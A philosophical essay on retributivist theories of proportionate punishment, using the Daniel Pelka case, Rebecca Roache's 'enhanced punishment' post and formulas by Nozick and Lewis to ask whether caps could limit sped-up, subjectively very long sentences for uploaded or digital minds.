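# Proportionality limits within retributivism and the punishment of digital minds

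## Retributive punishment and the digital sentences that may become possible

Retributivism is the family of views that an offender's desert justifies punishment, or at least limits it. Desert is what a person merits because of what they have done. A judge who jails a thief to frighten other thieves is considering the sentence's effects, whereas a retributivist judge considers what the thief deserves for the theft. Philosophers long dismissed retributivism as a relic, but it has recovered since about the 1970s and is again one of the main proposed justifications for punishment.

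The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014), in the text as revised in November 2026, builds the view from three claims:

1. People who culpably commit serious wrongs deserve to suffer punishment in proportion to the wrong.
2. It is right, or good in itself, for a legitimate punisher to give them that punishment, whatever else comes of it.
3. It is wrong to punish people who do not deserve it, or to punish the guilty beyond what is proportionate.

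The appeal of the idea that the guilty should get what they deserve is clearest when punishment would do no other good. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical convicted rapist whom illness has since left unable to attack anyone. He could live comfortably on a tropical island while the public watches film of him in prison clothes and believes that he is suffering. Nobody needs protection from him, and the film deters others as well as a real sentence would. Many people still think he should be punished. Retributivism's ban on punishing people more than they deserve is also appealing. Someone who cares only about consequences has a reason to punish a minor offender savagely if that deters best, whereas a retributivist can simply object that the offender does not deserve it.

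Positive retributivists hold that desert gives a reason, or a duty, to punish the guilty as much as they deserve. Michael Moore, the legal philosopher whom critics usually have in mind, treats desert as a sufficient reason to punish. Negative retributivists accept only the prohibitions on punishing the innocent and on punishing the guilty more than they deserve. They justify punishment on other grounds, usually deterrence or public safety. Limiting retributivists think that desert sets a range of severity rather than an exact amount. In Norval Morris's version, which Frase (1997) describes in *Sentencing Principles in Theory and Practice*, desert sets an upper limit on severity and occasionally a lower one, and deterrence, equality and parsimony (a preference for the least punishment that is sufficient) determine the sentence within those limits. Most contemporary retributivists accept both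 the positive and the negative claims, according to the original 2014 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. A few, including Michael McKenna, defend a retributivism that does not require punishment to be proportionate.

### Proportion, ceilings and caps

Punishments can be proportionate in two senses, and the difference matters more when sentences can be very long. Ordinal proportionality requires that worse crimes get worse punishments and equal crimes get equal ones, so a burglar should get more than a shoplifter. Cardinal proportionality requires that the absolute amount of punishment fit the crime, whatever other crimes receive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to the Notion of Retributive Proportionality* gives the example of 40 years in prison for littering, which is too much even if every more serious crime gets a longer term. A court could multiply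 all its sentences by a thousand without changing their order, so ordinal proportionality alone does not rule out prison terms of many thousands of years.

The legal philosopher Mitchell Berman (2020) argues that the consensus among retributivists on proportional punishment is superficial. Some who endorse proportionality object only to punishment that is too harsh, while others also object to punishment that is too lenient. They also disagree about whether the principle can yield absolute judgments at all.

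The ceiling for a crime is the most punishment that an offender deserves for it. A cap is a rule, agreed or imposed, that forbids any punishment above a stated limit. The legal scholar Marah Stith McLeod (2023) wants courts to treat the ceiling as a cap. The judge would first fix the maximum that desert allows, and only then consider deterrence or public safety, with no power to exceed that maximum. A legislature could also set a cap at a different level. A cap at or above the ceiling forbids only punishments that a believer in the ban on excess already rejects. Positive retributivists will want a reason for a cap below the ceiling, because it rules out punishment they think the offender deserves.

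### The Pelka case and Roache's four technologies

On 2 August 2013 an English judge sentenced Magdelena Luczak and her partner, Mariusz Krezolek, for the murder of Luczak's four-year-old son, Daniel Pelka. Over about six months they had starved and beaten him, forced him to swallow salt and held him under cold water until he lost consciousness. He died of a head injury in March 2012. Murder carries a mandatory life sentence, so the judge had to decide how long the pair must serve before a parole board could consider releasing them. The judge started at 15 years and raised the term to 30 (Cox, 2013, *R v Mariusz Krezolek and Magdelena Luczak*).

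The same day the Oxford philosopher Rebecca Roache, in *Enhanced punishment*, a post on the university's Practical Ethics blog, called this penalty "almost laughably inadequate". The killers would have food, clean cells, exercise, medical care and a complaints procedure, all of which they had denied to Daniel. Roache asked whether technology could make such a sentence more severe without inhumane methods or a large change in the law, and suggested four ways:

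- Drugs or other treatments that halt ageing could turn a life sentence into several hundred years.
- A prison service could upload a convict's mind to a computer and run it far faster than a brain, so that the convict lives through a very long sentence in a short time.
- Prisons could make time seem to pass more slowly, by drawing on research into how fear, drugs, meditation and body temperature change the sense of duration.
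- Robots could replace prison officers. Human officers are safer when prisoners are fairly content, and this keeps conditions from becoming too unpleasant.

Readers pointed out that some of the legal detail was wrong. Thirty years was the minimum, and English judges can also order that a murderer never leave prison. Neither killer served even three years. ITV News' *Killer stepfather of Daniel Pelka found dead in prison* (2016) reported that Krezolek died in January 2016, six months after Luczak. Death has limited every prison sentence so far, without any legislature having to enact that limit, and a term of several hundred years has in practice meant a few decades. Life extension and uploading would remove that limit.

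Readers also objected that the proposals amounted to torture, and press coverage in March 2014 presented Roache as supporting them. She added a note to the post saying that she does not advocate these punishments. In *The future of punishment*, she repeated that she endorses none of them and described the work as an exercise in philosophy.

Roache (2014) explains the puzzle behind the post more clearly in an April 2014 interview, *More cyborg justice*. She imagines letting people choose between Daniel's fate and 30 years in prison. She suspects that nobody would choose Daniel's, which would mean that the killers are deprived of less than he was. The law rules out anything harsher as inhumane. Roache asks whether "pure" retributivists, for whom desert is all that matters in punishment, would have to endorse technology that could make punishment more severe without making it inhumane. Her first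 answer was that they would.

The test probably shows that Daniel suffered more than his killers would have suffered in prison. It shows that their sentence was too light only if punishment ought to match the wrong. That is roughly the old rule of an eye for an eye, or *lex talionis*, which Roache says she does not favour. One reader commented under the original post that a retributivist can ask for a penalty that is very severe in absolute terms without expecting it to come close to what the victim went through. Such a retributivist can accept the test's result and still keep the 30-year sentence.

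Roache became less sure of her first answer and came to think it unclear how a new method changes the severity of a punishment. Many American prisoners sentenced to death appeal for life imprisonment instead, so prisoners do not always consider a longer sentence worse. She also suspects that much of what people mean by "humane" is "familiar". If so, that is a reason to be wary both of trusting present-day prisons and of dismissing new methods out of hand.

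### A thousand years in under nine hours

Of the four technologies, uploading changes the scale of punishment most. Roache took her figures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had considered a mind running a million times faster than a human brain. Such a mind would live through 1,000 years in about 8 hours and 46 minutes of clock time (Bostrom and Roache both put it at eight and a half hours), and a 30-year sentence would be over in about 16 minutes. If a court instead sentenced it to 30 calendar years, the prisoner would experience 30 million years, so a statute that sets sentences in years would have to specify whether it means calendar years or years as the prisoner experiences them.

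Subjective time is time as a mind experiences it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that it is the right measure of how much a digital mind gains from a longer life, and the same reasoning seems to apply to how much a mind loses in prison. They expect that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions, because computer chips already switch millions of times faster than neurons fire.

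A digital mind's punishment could be prolonged, lasting longer in subjective time than a human life allows, or amplified, meaning more intense at each moment than ordinary penalties, though it may be brief. Shulman and Bostrom think a digital mind might feel bliss or misery that no human brain can produce, because evolution tuned human pleasure and pain to the needs of reproduction and an engineer would not have to keep those settings. They rightly present this as more speculative than speeding up a digital mind, because speed depends on hardware that engineers already understand fairly well, while the upper limit of suffering depends on facts about consciousness that nobody knows.

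Of the methods Roache discusses, life extension and uploading would prolong punishment, and robot officers would amplify it. Drugs that slow the sense of time are harder to classify. A drugged prisoner may feel that a day has lasted a week without having had a week's worth of thoughts, whereas an uploaded prisoner whose mind is sped up would live through every year of a thousand-year sentence.

All of this is hypothetical, since nobody has uploaded a human mind. MIT's McGovern Institute reports that many neuroscientists consider the task beyond present technology and computing power. Mapping a fly's brain, which is the size of a poppy seed, took hundreds of scientists six years. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), working models of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, but a human brain has about a million times as many neurons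 as a fruit fly's. In March 2026, posts about a demonstration by the company Eon Systems spread online as news of a "fruit fly upload". Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* (2026) treats that description as a misunderstanding.

Uploading a murderer by scanning their brain also raises a philosophical problem, particularly for retributivists. The scan might move the murderer into the computer, or it might only make a copy. A copy may never have killed anyone, and retributivists forbid punishing the innocent. Roache doubts that philosophers will ever settle the question well enough for courts to rely on uploading. The problem does not arise if a digital mind, a mind that runs on a computer, commits the crime itself, but such a mind might not be conscious and so might be unable to suffer. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built machine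 could be conscious.

### The standard case

One simple case makes it possible to compare what different retributivists are committed to. A person murders someone, is fully responsible for it, and is certainly guilty. The court can choose among three sentences:

- 30 ordinary years in prison, the minimum term in the Pelka case.
- 1,000 subjective years, which a computer runs in under nine hours.
- Punishment without end.

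The mind that did the killing serves the sentence, and each subjective day is like a day in an ordinary prison, so only the length differs. The second sentence is about 33 times as long as the first, and unending punishment is infinitely longer than either. An amplified version of the case would keep the sentence at 30 years but make each day worse.

The case is worth arguing over because retributive convictions are found in religious groups and other illiberal communities, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, as well as in modern liberal states. Suppose that communities with very different moralities each govern themselves under a few shared rules, and that some of them can run digital minds. A cap on punishment is an obvious candidate for a shared rule. Its supporters might defend it by arguing that all suffering is bad, whoever suffers, or that retribution is barbaric. A retributivist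 community would deny both claims and see the cap as other people's morality forced on it.

If the community's own principles already condemn 1,000 years for one murder, its neighbours can defend the cap by asking it to keep to its own limit rather than adopt a foreign value. But this defence works only for communities that accept the ban on excess, and it supports only a cap at or above the ceiling they recognise. It gives a community no reason to agree if that community puts the ceiling for murder above 1,000 years or believes there is none.

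## Desert as a maximum only

Negative retributivists, who treat desert only as a maximum, should accept a cap on sentences more readily than other retributivists. They do not count guilt as a reason to punish, so a court that wants to impose 1,000 subjective years needs some other reason.

The name comes from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. In *Retributivism*, he placed a third, permissive principle between the negative "must not" and the positive "ought": we may punish the guilty, up to a proportionate degree. This principle is separate because a ban on punishing the innocent does not imply that anyone may punish the guilty. That conclusion also requires the premise that wrongdoers lose their immunity from punishment in proportion to their guilt.

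Mackie thought that the negative principle had much wider support than the positive one. Many people are sure that it is wrong to punish the innocent, or to punish the guilty more than their guilt warrants. They are far less sure that a past crime is in itself a reason to inflict a penalty, once deterrence and similar benefits are set aside. The two principles also have different foundations. Individual rights explain why a state must not jail an innocent person, but not why it ought to make a guilty one suffer.

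The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reached a similar position by separating two questions. He first asked why a society should have a system of punishment at all, and answered that it reduces future wrongdoing, which he called the system's general justifying aim. He then asked whom the system may punish and how much, which he called the question of distribution. Here he thought the difference between guilt and innocence matters for its own sake. Gardner (2008), in *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*, explains that Hart always counted the offender's suffering as a harm done by the system, never as a benefit, however guilty the offender.

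Hart did not think the aim of reducing crime could produce the rules of distribution by itself. Jeremy Bentham had argued that punishing people who could not have been deterred, such as the insane, is pointless. Hart replied that punishing them might still deter others, so a state that cared only about reducing crime could have a reason to do it. He also did not think the rules depend on a wish to make the wicked suffer. Nazi law forbade people to help the sick of persecuted groups. Although breaking that law was not morally wrong, Hart thought it would have been a further injustice to punish people who had not broken it.

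The split also helps with a problem Feinberg discusses in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*. Courts punish a more blameworthy thief more heavily than a less blameworthy one, even if both stole the same sum. That looks unjustifiable if the criminal law exists only to prevent harm. Hart could answer that punishment exists to prevent harm, while relative wickedness helps determine how much each thief gets.

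Mackie doubted that people could be content with this compromise. He thought most of us are uneasy about penalising someone for the benefit of others unless we can also say that the person deserves it. But he offered this as a fact about human sentiment, which he explained by the evolution of gratitude and resentment. He thought every argument for the positive principle failed.

The word "desert" creates a more technical difficulty for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if desert sets the limit, the offender deserves punishment up to that limit, and there is normally a reason to give people what they deserve. It suggests saying instead that the wrongdoer forfeits the right not to suffer proportionate punishment. But it is then hard to explain why someone who commits a worse wrong should forfeit more. A pure forfeiture theory might only balance the burden on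 the offender against the public's need for protection, regardless of the gravity of the crime. Negative retributivists who want a limit that depends on the crime probably still need some notion of desert.

### A range of sentences

Norval Morris thought desert too imprecise to yield an exact sentence, so he preferred a range of "not undeserved" ones. A judge can be certain that a sentence is too harsh without knowing which sentence would be exactly right. McLeod (2023), in *Preventing Undeserved Punishment*, borrows Supreme Court justice Lewis Powell's example of a mandatory life sentence for overtime parking. One can reject that sentence without having any view on the correct fine.

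Sentencing ranges for different crimes can overlap, so a judge concerned with public safety might give a longer sentence to a robber who seems likely to rob again than to a murderer who no longer endangers anyone.

The upper and lower limits of the range need not be equally firm. Richard Frase favours limits that are "softer down than up", so that courts observe the upper limit strictly but may go below the lower one more freely. McLeod defends this asymmetry by arguing that excessive punishment unjustly condemns and stigmatises a person, whereas leniency may anger victims but stigmatises nobody and can be an act of mercy. In *Retributivism and the Proportionality Dilemma*, however, Ryberg (2021) knows of no principled argument from justice for treating the two limits differently.

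The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, adopted the scheme in the revised sentencing provisions of its Model Penal Code. The drafters acknowledged borrowing from Morris. Their commentary describes desert as an upper limit on the government's power to change an offender or influence future events.

The scheme is easier to apply with three quantities: the ceiling C, the floor F (zero for a negative retributivist), and N, the least punishment that achieves the court's other aims.

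- If N lies between F and C, the sentence is N.
- If N is above C, the court stops at C, and its other aims go partly unmet.
- If N is below F, the court imposes F, and desert alone justifies the difference between N and F.

McLeod's version of limiting retributivism has no minimum sentence, but limiting retributivists who insist on one keep a little of the positive view. If they set the minimum for murder at 1,000 years, they would require that sentence even when it did no good.

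### Lippke on what the constraints imply

The philosopher Richard Lippke argues that people who adopt the negative view have paid too little attention to what it commits them to. They usually treat the bans on punishing the innocent and on excessive punishment as two limits on a policy of crime control, and then focus on crime control. Lippke thinks these limits leave much less room for such a policy than this approach suggests.

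Desert-based limits apply to what the state may make a crime. This seems right, since a ban on punishing the innocent would protect nobody if a legislature could make people guilty by outlawing whatever it liked. The limits also apply to which beings the state may punish. This would matter for digital minds, because a mind that cannot grasp or respond to moral reasons is not guilty in the relevant sense, however much harm it does. Finally, they limit the severity of punishment in both the cardinal and the ordinal sense.

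Lippke adds a third constraint, against degradation. In trying to reduce crime, the state must not treat offenders as if they were not moral beings or let punishment erode their capacity for moral responsibility. This constraint also has practical support, because people who respond to moral reasons are less likely to offend. Together these considerations lead Lippke to a crime policy very different from one based on frightening the public and locking up dangerous people.

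The added constraint applies to both prolonged and amplified punishment. A thousand years in an ordinary prison could plausibly destroy a humanlike mind's ability to understand why it is there, though nobody knows what the effect would be. Thirty years at an intensity that left no room for thought might do the same. A negative retributivist could then object to either sentence even if its total severity stayed under the ceiling. The objection would not apply if the prison kept the digital mind sane and reflective throughout.

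### The standard case

A negative retributivist asks whether each of the three sentences for murder is no more severe than the murderer deserves, and whether it is needed for any further aim, such as preventing crime.

A sentence of thirty ordinary years passes the first test on most views of what murder deserves. Unending punishment fails if there is any finite ceiling on deserved punishment. A thousand years fails for anyone who puts that ceiling at or near a natural lifetime. Morris's approach is useful here because people can see that a sentence is far above the ceiling without specifying exactly where it is. A community that puts the ceiling higher will disagree, and this test gives it no reason to lower its ceiling.

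Hart's rules might not exclude the 1,000-year sentence at this stage. According to Nayfeld, in *Sentencing*, Hart required only ordinal proportionality in maximum penalties, though he also ruled out individual sentences above the maximum and inhuman or degrading punishment. A code with maximums of 1,000 years for murder and 300 for robbery could meet the ordinal requirement. To reject the sentence, Hart would have to argue that it is inhuman or unnecessary.

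A court might also ask whether it can exceed the ceiling in an emergency. Ryberg imagines a murderer who deserves 20 years, and a terrorist attack that the state can prevent only by holding the murderer for one extra day. Few people would let thousands die to avoid that extra day. Most retributivists who discuss the matter therefore allow grave consequences to override the limit. Hart allowed the same for the ban on punishing the innocent, though he insisted that something of separate value is lost when the ban is overridden. Ryberg objects that nobody can say how grave the consequences must be. It seems more plausible that the reason must be stronger the larger the excess, and if so, exceeding a 30-year ceiling by 970 years would require an extraordinary reason.

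The second test is harder for the 1,000-year sentence to pass, because the usual reasons for long sentences mostly do not apply to it. Long prison terms protect the public by keeping dangerous people away from it, but a murderer who serves 1,000 subjective years in under nine hours is kept away only for those hours. Unending punishment would keep the murderer away permanently, but so would secure confinement in decent conditions. Reform could justify some subjective time, perhaps decades, but it is hard to see why it would require a millennium.

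The remaining possible justification is deterrence, since some potential murderers might fear 1,000 years more than 30. The court would need evidence that the additional 970 years prevent murders that the first 30 do not, and the American Law Institute considers the deterrent effect of marginal increases in severity especially doubtful. Deterrence also works through what the public believes, as with the faked prison film in the encyclopedia's island example. Courts have good reasons not to lie about sentences, but those reasons don't require the longer term, because an honest court could announce a shorter one.

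Suppose that a community puts the ceiling for murder above 1,000 years, and that 30 years achieves everything useful that punishment can achieve. The murderer deserves the other 970 years, in the sense that they would not be excessive. Under the permissive principle, the murderer has also lost any right against them. But a negative retributivist has no reason to inflict them, because permission to punish is not a reason to punish. For Hart, that is enough to rule them out, because suffering is bad and the extra years would achieve nothing useful.

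Hart's conclusion depends on counting the suffering as bad. Someone who thought the suffering of the guilty was neither good nor bad would have no reason to impose the 970 years, and not much reason to refrain. Hart's premise is close to the claim that all suffering is bad, which a retributivist community may well deny. A weaker premise would be enough, namely that anyone who deliberately inflicts serious harm needs a reason. Many retributivists could accept that, though positive retributivists will reply that desert is the reason.

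How strict the test is also depends on which aims a community allows. Mackie mentions the theory that punishment is justified by the satisfaction it gives to victims and to others outraged by the crime. He dismisses it as an account of retribution, since it would make penalties depend on how vindictive the victims happened to be, and since widespread satisfaction presupposes that many people already hold retributivist views. But in a community of retributivists, people do hold those views. If they would be satisfied by nothing less than 1,000 years, and satisfaction is a permitted aim, then the sentence has a use. A negative retributivist who wants the second test to limit anything has to exclude this aim, or give it little weight against 1,000 years of imprisonment.

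### Whether desert is vague

The legal scholar Paul Robinson thinks Morris and his followers overestimate how much room desert leaves for other aims. In *The A.L.I.'s Proposed Distributive Principle of 'Limiting Retributivism'* (2003), he supports the Institute's text but argues that it will amount to pure desert in practice. He reasons that more blameworthy offenders must receive more punishment than less blameworthy ones, that ordinary people make fine distinctions of blame, and that a liberal democracy should be willing to inflict only a limited range of punishments. Each grade of blame therefore gets a narrow band within that range, and other aims can change a sentence only slightly.

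A hypothetical scale with sixty grades of blame and a 30-year maximum leaves six months for each grade. Adding two years to one offender's sentence for deterrence would make it longer than the sentences of people who had done worse. The ranges for robbery and murder could no longer overlap.

This is a good objection to wide ranges within a fixed scale, but it does not show where the scale should end. Robinson derives the upper end from what a liberal democracy ought to be willing to inflict, and a community with digital prisons may be neither liberal nor democratic. If its scale ran to 1,000 years, the same sixty grades would each span almost 17 years, and the ranking would be just as good. Research on shared intuitions does not help much either. Ristroph (2006), in *Desert, Democracy, and Sentencing Reform*, notes that people largely agree that a murderer should get more than a car thief,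 but agree much less on whether the car thief should get one year or ten.

Robinson raises another problem for the second test. He argues that punishing people as the community thinks they deserve may be the best way to prevent crime, because people more readily obey a law they regard as just. If so, a community convinced that murder deserves 1,000 years might have a crime-prevention reason to impose that sentence. But the argument would count equally against the sentence in a community that found it grotesque, and it makes the sentence depend on opinions that may change.

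### Pressure towards the ceiling

Another worry is that judges may treat the maximum as a target. It is nearly always conceivable that a harsher sentence would deter more, so a judge who is free to go up to C may always impose C. Worse, C itself may rise. Ristroph argues that desert has proved "more illimitable than limiting" because people change their idea of what offenders deserve to fit whatever punishments seem useful. American penalties for repeat offenders grew much harsher over about fifty years, and people still called them deserved.

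McLeod, who defends desert as a limit, cites experimental support for the worry. In a 1980 study by John Monahan and Mary Ruggiero, people thought an offender with a 20% chance of reoffending deserved a sentence of slightly more than one to two years, and one with an 80% chance deserved almost five to six years. But the risk of future crime should make no difference to what someone deserves for a past one.

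The American record is similarly mixed. Frase calls limiting retributivism the "consensus" model of sentencing in the United States, and even Ristroph accepts that it roughly describes how most people think. The Supreme Court has used desert to forbid the death penalty for offenders under 18 and for the rape of an adult. Yet most state statutes list desert alongside deterrence and public protection without giving it priority. Alaska's statute allows imprisonment if the defendant deserves it or if the public needs protection.

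McLeod's clearest example is Atdom Patsalis, whom an Arizona jury convicted of 25 theft-related offences, mostly burglaries of homes, committed over three months when he was 21. None caused physical injury. Each offence carried a sentence of 15 years or less, but the judge made him serve all but two of the sentences one after another, for a total of 292 years. The judge called the result "fairly harsh" and said it would send a message. On appeal, the state courts found no single sentence excessive and never asked whether he deserved the total. In 2022 a federal appeals court let the sentence stand. Patsalis can serve it only until he dies, but an uploaded prisoner could serve all 292 years.

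McLeod's answer is procedural. Judges should settle desert before anything else, keep evidence about future risk out of that first stage, assess the total for all the offences together, and state the maximum on the record, where it is harder to revise later. These steps would make it harder for a judge to reason from deterrence to the belief that burglars deserve centuries of punishment, though they would not stop a judge who sincerely believed it.

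McLeod answers the concern that sentences will drift up to a fixed maximum by arguing that judges also weigh other considerations. Statutes require them to consider several aims, crowded dockets push them towards leniency, and a state may reasonably prefer to spend its money on schools or hospitals rather than on imprisoning people who deserve it. This fairly describes existing courts, but it is less reassuring about the punishment of digital minds, since a sentence that a computer runs in an afternoon might cost less than a month in an ordinary prison. A judge would then have little reason to stop below the maximum except the prisoner's own suffering, and that would be a reason only if the judge counted it as bad.

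## An eye for an eye as a limit

Under McLeod's procedure, a judge must state the most punishment that an offender deserves, but the procedure does not specify that maximum. *Lex talionis*, the eye-for-an-eye rule, is one way to find it. The rule, which many people think of as a licence for revenge, also limits punishment, since someone who put out one eye should lose no more than one eye, however angry the victim's family is. A community that believes in the rule therefore already has a maximum, and what matters for a cap is whether its maximum for murder is below 1,000 years.

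The rule addresses what an offender should undergo but leaves open why anyone should punish at all, as the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron stresses in his 1992 essay *Lex Talionis*. If an act was wrong the first time, repeating it on the offender needs a justification that the rule does not supply. Even a utilitarian could adopt the rule, on the theory that offenders understand and regret a crime soonest when something like it is done to them. A negative retributivist can therefore use the rule purely as a limit. A positive retributivist who accepts it will also treat equality as a target.

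### Kant and Hegel on equality

Immanuel Kant called the standard for punishment a principle of equality and compared it to the pointer on a pair of scales. He wrote that whoever steals from another steals from himself. Waldron takes this to mean that punishment shows offenders what it would be like for them if everyone acted as they did.

Kant thought a thief should lose all security of property, rather than have the state steal from him in return, because a thief makes everyone's property insecure. The thief then owns nothing, and because the state will not feed him for free, he must work for it as a convict, either for a fixed period or indefinitely. An indefinite term ends at death for a human thief but might never end for a digital mind, so Kant's kind of equality does not guarantee a short sentence even for theft.

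Kant accepted only death as the punishment for murder. He thought even the most miserable life was unlike death, though he also insisted that the execution be free of maltreatment. A strict Kantian would reject both 30 years and 1,000 years in prison for murder because imprisonment is the wrong kind of penalty.

G. W. F. Hegel thought literal matching absurd, since the criminal might have only one eye or no teeth. He proposed that punishment equal the crime in "value" instead. A theft and a prison term are both injuries, so we can compare them as injuries, much as we can compare a horse and a house by price. On this account, *lex talionis* is a rule about the amount of punishment. Hegel made an exception for murder. He argued that a life is the whole of a person's existence, so no value can match it and the penalty must be the murderer's own life.

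This exception could be dangerous in a community that has digital prisons but no death penalty. Someone could argue that if no prison term equals a murder, then no term is too long for one, and even 1,000 years might look lenient. That argument ignores that Kant and Hegel each set a definite penalty of one life for one life, and that neither thought a murderer deserves unlimited punishment. But a community that wants to replace execution with imprisonment needs a way to convert death into years in prison, and neither Kant nor Hegel can provide one.

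### Matching what made the act wrong

Waldron's own version of the rule starts from the phrase "the same act". A particular killing happens once, and nobody can perform it again. A punishment can only be an act of the same type, and any act belongs to many types. Waldron sorts the features of an offence into three groups:

- its moral and legal status, such as being wrong or unlawful
- the features that make it wrong, such as being an intentional killing
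- the features that make no moral difference, such as happening on a Tuesday

Waldron restates the rule so that a punishment should have some or all of the features that made the offence wrong. It cannot share the wrongness itself, because a just punishment is not wrong, and there would be no point in matching irrelevant details of the offence, such as the day of the week it happened.

A murder by shooting is wrong because it kills someone, so the rule does not require a firing squad in particular. Waldron considers the view that killing is wrong because it radically disrupts an autonomous life, since putting a person into an irreversible coma seems about as bad, and in much the same way. If that is the best explanation, the punishment should radically disrupt the murderer's autonomous life. Execution does this, but other penalties might too, and Waldron mentions very restrictive confinement.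 The same method works for crimes with no obvious matching punishment. Fraud spreads uncertainty through business life, so a fraudster might do community service on days that a probation officer picks arbitrarily and announces at the last minute.

Waldron's version of the rule is more humane, but much less useful as a ceiling. He insists that the punishment must match the crime in kind, and that a defender of *lex talionis* need not rank crimes and penalties by size. The philosopher Matthew Kramer, who reviewed the essay for Jotwell in 2010, agrees that this separates the rule from both cardinal and ordinal proportionality. Thirty years in prison and 1,000 years in prison both radically disrupt a life, so a match in kind does not distinguish between them. Waldron's wording requires a minimum resemblance to the crime but does not forbid a punishment from going far beyond it.

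Waldron's reasons for the rule restore part of the limit. He thinks that if the purpose is to teach offenders what was wrong with their crimes, the message should be clear and "unencumbered". A murderer who has understood it after 30 years learns nothing more about the murder from another 970. That argument would not persuade a community that punishes for some other reason, and it sets no limit on how long the lesson may take.

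### Lewis's formula

Waldron mentions Robert Nozick's formula for calculating a numerical cap on punishment, r × H, where H is the size of the wrong and r is the offender's degree of responsibility, from 0 to 1. Waldron considers the formula incompatible with *lex talionis*. In *Unlocking Lex Talionis*, the legal scholar Christopher Lewis (2025) presents a similar formula as an interpretation of the rule and uses it to estimate, conservatively, how severe a punishment the rule would permit. The paper was first a Harvard working paper and then appeared in the *Journal of Legal Analysis* in 2026. In a reply in the same journal, *What do we need from an account of lex talionis?*, the philosopher Christopher Bennett (2026) describes Lewis's method closely and then criticises it.

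Lewis calculates the seriousness of a crime as

seriousness = H × r × c × m

- H is the harm at stake, meaning the loss to the victim's well-being. Lewis uses estimates of the costs of crime as a stand-in for it.
- r is the risk that the offender's conduct would cause that harm.
- c is the degree of control that the offender had.
- m is the badness of the offender's motive.

The last three each run from 0 to 1. The severity of a punishment is the offender's own loss of well-being, and the punishment fits when the two losses are equal. Lewis understands well-being as either pleasure and the absence of pain or the satisfaction of desires, because he thinks only theories of this sort let us compare one person's loss with another's.

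If any factor is zero, the crime has no seriousness, so someone with no control over what happened deserves no punishment, however great the harm. Luck doesn't affect seriousness, since two people who run the same risk commit equally serious crimes even if only one hurts anybody. Most important for very long sentences, no factor can exceed 1, so a wicked motive can prevent a reduction but cannot raise the sentence above the harm the offender risked.

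Lewis needs one fixed point to convert the seriousness of crimes into years in prison. He calculates that 40 years in an American prison is not too lenient for murder and, if anything, is too severe. He chose assumptions that count against his conclusion so that critics could not accuse him of rigging the result. With murder set at 40 years, he can use the scale to set sentences for crimes from rape down to petty theft.

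A burglary can illustrate the scaling, with inputs that are all invented. Let the harm of a murder be 100 units, and let a murder with r, c and m all at 1 correspond to the 40 years, so that each unit of seriousness is worth 0.4 years. Suppose that a burglary threatens 2 units of harm, that the harm is 90% likely, that the burglar is fully in control, and that the motive is greedy without being cruel, which earns it 0.5. Then:

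2 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.9 units

0.9 × 0.4 years = 0.36 years, or a little over four months

Twenty-five such burglaries would warrant nine years if the harms add up, whereas Atdom Patsalis, the Arizona burglar, received 292 years for 25 offences. The length of the sentence depends heavily on the estimate of harm. A burglary that threatened 10 units of harm would warrant 1.8 years instead of four months.

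Lewis concludes that respecting *lex talionis* would cut US prison time for crimes other than homicide at least tenfold. He argues that the rule, which critics often blame for harsh sentencing, explains what is wrong with mass incarceration.

### Why should punishment equal the wrong?

Bennett mainly objects that Lewis never says why a punishment should equal the wrong. Proportion does not generally mean equality. Thanks for a favour should be in proportion to the favour, but it would be strange to insist that the thanks equal it. Bennett suspects that Lewis chose equality because it produces definite numbers, but many other methods would too, and Lewis gives no reason to prefer his.

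Bennett imagines a reader who dismisses the resulting short sentences as "soft liberal claptrap". Lewis could show this reader the arithmetic but could not explain why it matters. Lewis has told Bennett that he does not mean leniency to count in the formula's favour. A retributivist community might well be in this reader's position in the dispute over caps.

Several of Bennett's other objections concern the inputs:

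- Control and wickedness come in degrees, but it is doubtful that anyone can plot them on a numerical scale.
- Some wrongs do no harm, and some risks are too indefinite to measure.
- Harm can depend on how other people behave. A rape may do more damage in a society that stigmatises victims and cares for them badly, and the formula would then punish the rapist there more heavily, although the rapist is no more to blame.

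Bennett also doubts that any attractive theory of punishment would lead to this formula. The philosopher Antony Duff, for instance, holds that offenders deserve treatment that can serve as a meaningful penance, and it is hard to see why a penance should impose a loss on the offender exactly equal to the victim's.

These are serious objections to the formula as a general theory of sentencing. They matter less in an argument with a community that professes an eye for an eye, because that community already accepts the missing premise and the calculation only shows what follows from it. The principle is also easier to defend as a limit than as a target, since believers need only hold that nobody should suffer more than the wrong they did, and can leave open whether wrongdoers should suffer as much. But Bennett's objection seems decisive when a community's retributivism has nothing to do with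 matching the punishment to the wrong.

Bennett would base proportion on condemnation and apology, which can also be excessive or inadequate. He suggests that punishment should be a partial and temporary withdrawal of respect, expressed through the penance that offenders would willingly accept if they were properly sorry. Requiring the withdrawal to be temporary rules out unending punishment. It is also hard to believe that a repentant murderer would have to volunteer for 1,000 years to show enough remorse, though a community with severe customs of penance might disagree. Bennett gives no figures and does not think a theory of proportion has to.

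### One unit for victim and prisoner

Comparing a punishment with a wrong requires a unit that applies to both. Bambauer and Roth (2021) propose finding one by surveying people on how much time in prison they would endure to avoid becoming the victim of a particular crime. Courts could then strike down sentences that are grossly disproportionate to the harm. Roache makes a similar comparison by imagining a choice between Daniel Pelka's fate and 30 years in prison.

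The need for a common unit leads to an argument about sped-up sentences:

1. To judge whether a punishment exceeds a wrong, one has to measure both in the same unit.
2. People measure a victim's suffering as the victim lived through it. Daniel's last six months were terrible because of what they were like for him.
3. So they should measure a prisoner's suffering as the prisoner lives through it.
4. A sped-up prisoner lives through every day of a sentence of 1,000 subjective years.
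5. The sentence therefore counts as 1,000 years, even though a clock in the courtroom shows less than nine hours.

Someone could escape the conclusion by using clock time for victims too. Suppose a kidnapper uploads an innocent person and keeps them in a simulated cell for 1,000 subjective years, which takes about nine hours of clock time. A community that regarded this as a nine-hour kidnapping could consistently regard its own sentence as a nine-hour punishment. But few communities seem likely to take that view of the victim.

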